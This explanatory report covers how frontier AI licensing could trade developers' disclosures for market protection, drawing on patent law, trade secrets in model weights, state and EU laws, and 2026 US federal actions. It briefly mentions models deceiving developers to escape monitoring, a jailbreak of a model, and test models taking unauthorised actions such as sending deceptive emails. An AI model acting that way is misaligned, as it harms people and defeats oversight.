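# Trading disclosure for market protection in the licensing of frontier AI

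## What does it mean to trade disclosure for market protection?

In a trade of disclosure for market protection, a government gives a company a legal advantage, or permission to enter a market, in return for information the company would otherwise keep to itself. Patents are the best-known example. An inventor explains in writing how an invention works, the patent office publishes the explanation, and the inventor may stop others from using the invention for a limited number of years. Laws on new drugs, pesticides and the sale of shares include similar exchanges. Since 2023, executives, researchers and legislators have proposed that governments license the developers of the most capable AI models. Such a licence could in principle work the same way, with the developer revealing what it knows about its models in return for something valuable.

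A drug maker knows how the patients in its trials fared. Similarly, an AI company knows how its newest model behaved in tests before release, how it trained the model and how well it guards it. Officials, customers and scientists want this information too, but disclosing it can help rivals, so the company has a reason to withhold it. A government can order the company to disclose, or it can offer market protection in exchange. Market protection is any legal advantage that shields a firm's returns, from an exclusive right to immunity from some lawsuits. The offer often carries pressure, because a company that declines may be kept out of the market.

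A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model when better ones appear. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models partly by the danger they pose, as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. They concede that this wording is too loose for a statute and suggest that regulators might begin with models whose training takes a very large amount of computation.

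A frontier licence is government permission that a developer needs in order to train, use or release a frontier model. (Software companies also use "licence" for the contract that lets a customer use a program, which is a different thing.)

### What the firm discloses, to whom, and for what

Any disclosure bargain turns on three questions: what the company discloses, who receives it, and what the company gets in return.

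What a company discloses matters because some facts are far more useful to a rival than others. A full account of how to make a product lets a competitor copy it. Safety test results may reveal little about how to make the product, though they can save a competitor the cost of running the test. An account of the company's debts and lawsuits does not help anyone build a product.

The recipient matters at least as much. In regulator-only disclosure, a public authority gets the information and must keep it confidential. In restricted disclosure, approved outsiders such as auditors or researchers see it under conditions. Public disclosure makes it available to everyone, including rivals and foreign governments, and cannot be undone.

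In return for disclosure, governments can offer several things. An exclusive right lets its holder stop others from using an invention. Data exclusivity is narrower. It bars a regulator, for a set period, from relying on one firm's test data to approve a rival's product. A safe harbour protects a firm from a legal claim if it meets stated conditions. The authority can also promise to keep what it learns secret, which is easy for it to do and may be very valuable to the firm. Finally, the state can give permission to sell, which is valuable only because the law forbids selling without it. Unlike an exclusive right, permission does not hold back a competitor who obtains the same permission.

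The table sets out four established American regimes on these questions.

| Regime | What the firm discloses | Who receives it | What the firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | How to make and use the invention | Everyone | A right to exclude others for a limited term |
| Drug data exclusivity | Laboratory and clinical trial data | Mainly the regulator | Permission to sell, and a period in which rivals cannot win approval on the strength of its data |
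| Pesticide registration | Composition and safety tests | The regulator, with much of the safety data open to the public | Permission to sell, a period of exclusive use of its data, then payment from rivals who rely on it |
| Securities registration | Business, finances and risks | Everyone | Permission to offer its securities to the public |

These regimes differ in kind, so a proposal to license AI "like drugs" can mean something quite different from one to license it "like patents". Patents are meant to make inventions public. Competitors may read about an invention while its patent lasts and use it once the patent ends.

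Under data exclusivity for drugs, most of the data stays with the regulator. A company making a cheap copy can profit from the original trials without reading them, as long as the regulator accepts them as proof that the copy is safe too. Data exclusivity delays when the regulator can rely on the trials in this way, but it does not by itself give scientists or patients access to the data.

A promise of confidentiality can limit how the government uses the data that companies submit. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, recounts the 1984 Supreme Court case *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. Companies had to submit proprietary data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register a pesticide. The Court held that the agency could not use data submitted while the statute promised confidentiality to approve competitors' products, unless it compensated the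 company that had supplied the data.

Securities registration gives a company access to investors but no exclusivity. Anthropic, a frontier developer, filed its registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), in October 2026. According to the cover, nobody may sell the shares until the registration takes effect, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has neither approved the shares nor vouched for the accuracy of the prospectus. The government therefore opens a market in return for information without certifying that the information is true or that the product is good, which is considerably less than a licence based on a safety judgement would do.

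### Why AI developers keep secrets

A frontier developer that makes no bargain keeps the protection it already has, which is mostly secrecy. A trade secret is information that is valuable because rivals do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's most valuable trade secret is usually its model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* describes a trained model as two files, a simple program that sets out the model's structure and a much larger file of weights, which express the connections in its neural network. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model.

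Model weights are unusually dangerous to lose because months of engineering, large collections of data and the spending on computing all go into one file. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on guarding weights in rented data centres, points out that a competitor who gets hold of the file can run or adapt the model at negligible cost. In an amended registration statement, its *S-1/A*, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, lists the compromise of source code and model weights among the risks to investors.

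Copyright offers little help. It protects the program that runs the model, because people wrote it, but a thief can run the same weights with a separately written program of the same structure. An automated process produces the weights themselves. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) gives two reasons why American copyright may not protect them: no human directly authored them, and they are functional, and the copyright statute excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation". Some lawyers reply that engineers' high-level control of training could count as authorship. As of mid-2026, no American court had squarely accepted copyright in weights, according to Chambers' legal guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026).

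Patents do not cover bare numbers either. They can cover a specific technical improvement in how a model works, though Chambers reports that the federal appeals court for patents has refused protection to generic machine learning merely applied to a new field. An applicant must also describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, a requirement called enablement. The patent office's appeal board rejected one set of AI claims because the application disclosed neither the algorithm nor how it produced its scores. The board upheld another set where the applicant had identified the type of model, its training inputs and outputs, and the training method. A developer can meet this requirement without depositing its training data, but the details it must disclose are close to the ones it most wants to hide.

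European law leaves a little more room for argument. The European Union gives database makers a separate right for 15 years if they have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. An article published by Wolters Kluwer makes the case for applying this right to weights. The main obstacle is a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that money spent on creating the contents does not count, only money spent on collecting contents that already exist. One answer in the article is that weights are only numbers, and numbers already exist. But by that reasoning nobody ever creates a numerical database, and the Court's distinction disappears. A better answer is that training arranges information already present in the training data. The French law firm Dreyfus (2026) concludes instead that a trained model is neither a database in the legal sense, nor a copyright work, nor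 a patentable invention without some further technical effect. Even if the right did cover weights, it belongs only to companies and individuals based in the EU, so American developers would not have it.

Trade secret law covers what these other rights miss. Chambers explains that it protects numerical values, abstract methods and even knowledge of what did not work. The owner doesn't have to register or disclose anything, and the protection lasts as long as the secret does. It also suits how AI advances. Musser argues that progress comes less from discrete inventions than from better data selection, large spending on computing, management technique and know-how, none of which fits neatly into a patent application. Secrecy is also practical, because a company can sell a model's answers without handing over the model, though it gives up that secret if it posts the weights for anyone to download.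 *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, lists the rewards of stealing a model among the industry's structural risks, and developers have arranged their businesses accordingly. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), wrote that the company offered its most powerful models as online services partly to protect its intellectual property, and that it shared their weights only with its partner Microsoft.

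Trade secret protection is limited. A rival who works out the same method independently owes nothing. Reverse engineering is also lawful, which matters in AI because one company can train a model on the outputs of another's. Once anyone publishes a trade secret, its protection ends permanently.

The patent comparison is awkward for AI. An inventor who publishes gives up secrecy and receives an exclusive right in return. A frontier developer that published its weights or training details would give up the only legal protection it has for most of them, and existing law provides no exclusive right in exchange. The developer gives up much less if it shares the same details with a regulator that keeps them confidential, because they remain secret. How much a developer gives up for a frontier licence therefore depends heavily on who reads the disclosures. In the United States, a law that forced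 publication might also require the government to pay compensation.

### Licensing proposals since 2023

None of the early licensing proposals became law. On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a national or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems. The agency should also be able to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", as The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported. According to BigDATAwire (2023), some observers disdained the idea and some AI experts applauded it. In the written version he submitted in June, Altman recommended licensing or registration above a capability threshold "alongside incentives for full compliance". That phrase is the closest he came to saying what developers would get in return, and he did not specify the incentives.

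In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, developed the idea further by separating a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence resembles drug approval, in that a company may sell its product once it shows that the product meets safety standards. They thought this might not be enough, because thieves can take a model before release and a company can make heavy use of a model it never releases. They also thought that licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk, and they wanted to reserve licensing for activities with evidence of possible large-scale harm. They advised regulators to collect only the information they clearly needed and to show it to few people, and the developer would receive permission in return for disclosing it.

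Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that September. In the outline from Blumenthal's office, developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would register information about them with an independent oversight body, which could audit companies seeking a licence. Independent researchers would get the data they needed to evaluate the models, and the public would get a database of models and serious incidents. The framework thus included every level of disclosure, from the regulator to the general public. It offered no market protection. Instead, it would have let people sue AI companies for a range of harms and denied those companies the legal shield that websites have for material their users post.

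*Certified Safe* followed in August 2024 with the most detailed procedure, modelled mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. A company would need authorisation before starting a training run above a large threshold of computation. To get it, the company would submit details of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how the model's capabilities would grow. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on requirements and on experiments to test them, and a model that passed would receive a document stating how the company could deploy it. *Certified Safe* also urged the regulator to secure the information it holds, so that approval does not damage competition. This proposal too drew on drug regulation, but it borrowed approval before sale, not data exclusivity.

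The Ban Superintelligence Act, which brought licensing back to Congress in 2026, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on advanced AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that developers would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure. In return for this very large disclosure, a developer would receive only the permit.

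Other bills offer developers relief from state laws, which comes closer to market protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would have set state rules aside for three years. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, combines audits and incident reports with uniform national standards meant to prevent a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

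None of these measures is law, and no government has enacted the full exchange for frontier AI, in which a developer needs a licence, must make specified disclosures to get it, and receives a defined market protection along with the licence.

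## What do frontier developers disclose today, and what do they get for it?

Frontier developers must already disclose a good deal of information to governments and the public, and they get little in return beyond the freedom to sell. As of December 2026, the duties in force come from California and the European Union. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's that do not take effect until 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no disclosure law for frontier AI. Since June 2026 the White House has relied on voluntary agreements and one abrupt use of export controls, which critics with very different politics describe as licensing under another name.

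### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), it was likely to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country. (A separate state law, AB 2013, deals with training data.)

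The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It does not cover models trained with less computation, even if they are equally capable. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after.

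A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents that involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Among other things, the framework must cover the developer's capability thresholds, its use of outside evaluators and the security of its unreleased weights. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments and their results. It may include this report in a system card, the technical document that developers often publish at launch.

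Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If someone's life is in imminent danger, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the Office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents.

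Officials will learn less from this than the list suggests, because they receive summaries and the statute gives the Office no power to inspect a model or demand the tests behind a summary. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so SB 53 may not require a developer to tell the state that a foreign government has stolen its weights. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

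Developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Developers initially decide what to remove and do not have to send the original to the state.

SB 53 gives developers very little in exchange for disclosure. A developer needs no permission to release a model in California, so the state can't offer permission as a reward. The law does keep the confidential reports out of public view and block new city and county rules on the same subject. It also lets a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, if the Office has approved one at least as strict. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for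 the smallest developer the law classifies as large.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as a way to collect evidence while AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. The paper adds that California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The statute supports this assessment, since it is detailed about what companies publish but gives little detail on how anyone checks it.

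### New York and Illinois from January 2027

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's definitions, publication duties and redaction rules almost word for word. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and may add reporting duties by regulation.

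New York, unlike California, also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a covered model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the office's costs. In form this is permission in return for information, the closest thing to a frontier licence in American state law. But the statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the act sets no safety test that a developer must pass before filing. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of the payment it owes. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

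The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same filing requirement, also starting in January 2027, and developers must renew their filings every year. Large developers do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. A developer that skips the annual audit risks the same penalties as in New York.

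The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the developer, and the developer cannot tie the fee to the result. The auditor gets whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the audit report and sends the same version to the state. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer can still redact it, so a private auditor paid by the developer will see more than the government does.

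Developers will probably follow these rules nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models across the country. Dougherty (2026) reports that state lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

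The EU's AI Act requires more technical detail than the American laws do, and most of it stays with the authorities. Its duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used in training. The Commission's AI Office can ask for much more, including the training method, data sources, computation used and test results. Developers must also give separate documentation to businesses that build products on their models. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, secure it and report serious incidents.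 The Commission can run its own evaluation and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive. Developers do not need official approval to launch a general-purpose model.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. It publishes summaries of these only if they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It must report the theft of model weights within five days even if no one is hurt, which SB 53 does not require. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

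Signing the code brings easier treatment. A developer can use the code to demonstrate that it complies with the act, and the Commission then focuses on whether the developer follows the code. The Commission can also count a developer's commitments under the code in its favour when setting a fine. A developer that doesn't sign has to prove compliance some other way and should expect more requests for information. The AI Office also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Signatories are not immune from the act or from private lawsuits, but of the laws described here, the EU's comes closest to rewarding a developer for agreeing to disclose more.

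| Law | Public disclosure | Regulator-only disclosure | What the developer may withhold from the public | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Safety framework, report on each model | Summaries of internal-use risks, incident reports | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details | Confidentiality, no new local rules |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | As in California, plus a list of developers that have filed | As in California, plus contact details | As in California | Permission to operate once it files and pays |
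| Illinois act (January 2027, audits from 2028) | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | Much as in New York | As in California | Permission to operate once it files and pays |
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | Summary of training content, some safety summaries | Technical documentation, full model reports, incident reports | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Simpler proof of compliance for signatories |

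### From a disclaimer to government approval in five weeks

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and federal action on frontier AI followed. President Trump planned to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the delay to concern that the May draft could hurt American competitiveness. The order Trump signed on 2 June was narrower than that draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

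Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Trump also told officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. The government would accept conditions on confidentiality and intellectual property. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

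Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to another Anthropic model, Fable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that the controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut both models down for everyone. The public learned from press reports that another private company had warned of a jailbreak, a way of getting Fable to ignore its safety limits. Anthropic negotiated privately with the White House to have the controls lifted. Fable returned after some weeks with tighter limits and now passes more requests to weaker models.

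OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman began his announcement with "Bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats that report as marking when government approval became a practice.

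In early August, officials presented the finished framework to the leading companies at the White House but chose not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reconstructed its contents from people familiar with the meeting and other press reports. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined either condition. A developer may submit a model that is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies then have up to 30 days to review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the developer's own staff may have limited use of it. Models with downloadable weights appear to fall outside the framework,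 and some of their makers worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" rivals.

The next step was a public accord on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence", which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

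The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. By 31 December, each company is to have both an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. The accord is still "nonbinding", according to a description quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

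### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that no single step created a licensing system but that together the steps amount to one, because the government decides which standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. It sees export controls on one company as an implicit threat to all the others. It also stresses the danger of favouritism. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February and trying to label it a "supply chain risk", and under secret rules an administration could give its own party early access and deny it to the opposition.

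Cato opposes licensing but reaches nearly the same conclusion. It calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than an open one. It regards Food and Drug Administration-style approval as deeply flawed, but such an agency at least has to decide on technical grounds, and companies can challenge its decisions. The White House justified the June controls verbally and produced no expert evaluation. Cato wants Congress to write clear limits into law, while the Center for American Progress wants courts to review any government restriction on a model and Congress to be able to override it.

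The administration's answer is in the order itself, which makes participation voluntary, disclaims licensing in section 3(c), and aims to protect government systems, hospitals, banks and utilities from attackers with powerful AI. The danger is real, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. In July the UK's AI Security Institute ran hacking tests in which two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. A later version of Mythos took 17 of the 19 actions. Nolan reports that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safety filters, so the result shows what the models can do more than how they behave in ordinary use.

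A real danger can justify government review without making the review voluntary. The critics have the stronger case that it is not voluntary, though their evidence consists of two episodes in one summer. No statute required OpenAI to wait in June. It waited two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, and it launched widely only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind. That is a reasonable inference, but OpenAI's own statement mentions only a request.

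Cato's claim that companies that refuse the tests will face retaliation fits the facts less well. By Anthropic's account, which Cato relays, the company had worked with officials to test its model and had received assurances that it was safe, but the controls came anyway. If that account is right, cooperating did not protect the company, which is a more serious problem for any disclosure bargain than punishment for refusing.

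A developer that opens a model to federal reviewers gets, at best, a release that officials will not oppose. It gains no exclusivity. OpenAI's green light in July did not stop anyone else from releasing an equally good model the next day, and the state laws and the EU code do not hold back competitors either. The developer also cannot rely on the June order to hold officials to the release date or the order's confidentiality conditions, because under section 5(c), a standard clause in such orders, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. The developer would have to find those rights in some other law.

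## How much useful knowledge does the patent bargain produce?

Patents, unlike any current arrangement for frontier AI, reward disclosure with a right to stop competitors from using the invention. Economists have measured how other inventors use patent disclosures and found moderate gains. Those gains come only from inventions that somebody chose to patent. Inventors who expect to keep a secret for a long time can choose not to patent, and frontier developers have good reasons to make that choice.

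### From application to expiry

A patent application contains a technical description and a set of claims, which are numbered sentences that define what others may not do without permission. The description must enable a skilled person to make and use the invention, though the inventor need not have built it (Chien 2016, *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure*). Many applications describe inventions at an early stage because the first person to file generally gets the patent. American law also requires inventors to disclose the best method they know of carrying out the invention, but Congress weakened that duty in 2011, according to *The Second Patent Bargain* (Morten 2026).

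The American patent office used to publish an application only when it granted the patent, and it never published the ones that failed. For applications filed since 29 November 2000, it normally publishes after 18 months, even if it has not yet decided whether to grant the patent. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, describe one large exception: an inventor who seeks no foreign patents can opt out and keep the application secret until the grant. (The government can also order secrecy for reasons of national security.)

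Once the patent office publishes an application, rivals can read the description, but the inventor cannot stop them from using the invention until the patent is granted. For half of the applications filed in 2005, that took more than 38 months. If the granted claims are substantially the same as the published ones, the owner can collect a reasonable royalty for use between publication and grant. The right to exclude ends 20 years after filing, though makers of drugs and some other regulated products can obtain up to five more years.

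Most of the world follows a similar timetable. A trade treaty requires its members to offer at least 20 years of protection from the filing date (Hall and Harhoff 2012, *Recent Research on the Economics of Patents*). A patent generally applies only in the country that granted it, so an inventor who wants protection in ten countries needs a patent in each.

The Supreme Court has long described patents as an exchange. In *Universal Oil* (1944), which Morten quotes, it described disclosure as what the inventor gives for the patent. It said the disclosure must be precise so that a skilled person can practise the invention once the patent expires, and so that the industry is warned until then of exactly what the patent covers. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp* (1974), the Court wrote that the government pays "the high price of 17 years of exclusive use", the term at the time, because publication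 adds to general knowledge.

In *Kewanee*, Harshaw Chemical had grown a 17-inch crystal and kept its methods secret instead of disclosing them in exchange for a patent. Several employees who had signed confidentiality agreements left for a competitor, Bicron, which soon grew one too. Bicron's side argued that federal patent law overrode the state law protecting Harshaw's secrets. The Supreme Court disagreed, so inventors may still choose secrecy and have the courts defend it.

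An inventor who claims more must disclose more. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), the drug maker Amgen had described 26 antibodies by their chemical sequences but claimed every antibody that did the same job, potentially millions more. The Court held the claims invalid because Amgen's instructions for finding the others were little more than "research assignments". Fraser (2023) notes in *Supreme Court rules invalid Amgen's patent on cholesterol-lowering drug* that a patent may still leave the reader a reasonable amount of experimentation, which varies with the invention, so meeting the enablement requirement doesn't guarantee that the instructions will work the first time.

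### Which secrets do inventors patent?

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows who will choose a patent over secrecy. Suppose an invention earns 10 a year for as long as nobody can copy it, and the inventor discounts future income at 5% a year. A secret leaks at a constant yearly rate *h*, perhaps through a departing employee or a rival who takes the product apart. The risk of a leak reduces the value of future income just as discounting does, so the two rates add and secrecy is worth 10/(0.05 + *h*).

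A patent removes the risk of copying for 20 years and then ends. If it protects the whole profit from the day of filing, it is worth 10 × (1 − e⁻¹)/0.05, or about 126. Secrecy is worth the same when *h* is about 2.9%, so the inventor does better with a patent if the risk is higher than that and with secrecy if it is lower.

| Yearly leak risk | Value of secrecy | Value of patent | Better choice | Chance the secret would last 20 years |
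|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 126 | Secrecy | 100% |
| 2% | 143 | 126 | Secrecy | 67% |
| 2.9% | 126 | 126 | Either | 56% |
| 5% | 100 | 126 | Patent | 37% |
| 10% | 67 | 126 | Patent | 14% |

A voluntary bargain therefore attracts the secrets least likely to last. A secret with a 10% annual risk of leaking lasts ten years on average, while the patent office publishes after 18 months, so the public still learns about the invention roughly eight and a half years sooner. But competitors then have to wait until year 20 to use it freely, ten years longer than if the inventor had kept it secret and it had leaked after ten years.

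The model makes the strong assumptions that profit never declines, that a leak ends all of it at once, and that the patent costs nothing, blocks every rival and survives any challenge in court. If the patent protected only half of the profit, the break-even leak risk would rise from 2.9% to about 10.8%, and many more inventors would prefer secrecy. The model also leaves out some reasons to patent. A second inventor might patent the same idea first, and Hall and Harhoff note that clear legal title helps young companies raise money from investors. Finally, the model treats the choice as all or nothing, but an inventor can patent one part of an invention and keep the rest secret. Chien argues that this lets inventors hold on to their most valuable secrets.

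Inventors' behaviour since 2000 is consistent with the model. Those who patent only in the United States can opt out of early publication, but a study described by Georgia Tech found that they overwhelmingly accept it, and that small inventors do too. People with a secret worth keeping had little reason to apply for a patent at all. Publication can also help to sell an invention. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that biomedical companies signed licensing deals about ten months sooner after the 2000 change.

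### Do other inventors learn from patents?

*Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (Ouellette, 2012) analyses 211 replies to a survey emailed to 1,078 nanotechnology researchers in late 2010. About three quarters of the replies came from academics. Of all respondents, 64% had read at least part of somebody else's patent for their research. Among those who had looked for technical information in patents, 60% found something useful, or 30% of all respondents. Some found practical details, such as recipes for preparing samples, that journal articles had left out.

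But only 38% of the patent readers thought they or another researcher could recreate the inventions without more information. That falls well short of what the courts describe, even allowing for the experimentation the law permits. Ouellette also asked a physicist, Vera Sazonova, to read four patents and applications on devices like one Sazonova had built. She thought only one gave a skilled reader enough information to reproduce the invention, and she called another "purely speculative".

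Nanotechnology is a hard test of whether patents are useful to researchers, because academics in the field publish most advances in journals and have less need of patents. But the survey may still overstate how useful patents are more generally, since only 20% of those contacted replied and Ouellette expected her results to apply better to other hard sciences than to software. In an older survey that covered industry more broadly, Wesley Cohen and colleagues asked managers of American manufacturers' research units in 1994 what had informed a recent project. Of those managers, 49% rated patents moderately or very important, compared with 62% for publications. In Japan the figure for patents was 85%.

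Surveys record what people think they learned. To measure whether access to patents leads to new inventions, economists have to separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of the exclusive right, which normally comes with it. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) does this by studying the opening of patent libraries before the internet, when most Americans could consult full patent documents only at a few designated libraries. Between 1975 and 1997, the patent office added libraries until every state had one. Exclusive rights were the same across the country throughout, so a new library changed only how easily local people could read patents.

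One study compared the area around each new patent library with areas around similar libraries in the same state that already held other government documents. Patenting within 15 miles of a new patent library rose by 8% to 20%, with a preferred estimate of 18%, or about 3.2 extra patents a year per 100,000 people. The effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles. The increase came mainly from patents that used technical words new to the region but already known elsewhere in the country, as one would expect if inventors were getting ideas from the documents. Patent quality did not fall.

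The library study has two weaknesses. The patent office or a local librarian could have chosen places that were about to become more inventive anyway, though patenting in the two groups of towns had been similar beforehand. Furman and colleagues also caution that easier access everywhere might discourage research, because inventors would expect others to build on their work sooner, and a comparison between towns cannot rule that out.

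The move to 18-month publication gives some evidence on that point, because it affected the whole country. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had warned the Senate that the change would harm inventors and stifle invention. Hegde and colleagues tested its effects on 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003, each with a "twin" application for the same invention in Europe. The European Patent Office had always published at 18 months, so the twins show what would have happened to citations without the American change.

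After the change, later patents cited the American applications 14.7% more often over ten years, and the wait for the first few citations fell by 25% to 29%. Very similar patents became less alike and inventors abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that fewer people were unknowingly duplicating each other's work. Firms whose patents had previously waited longest for publication increased their research spending. A firm whose disclosures came about 16 months earlier spent about 4% more. In the published version (2023), disclosure came about a year and a half earlier on average, compared with two years in the working paper.

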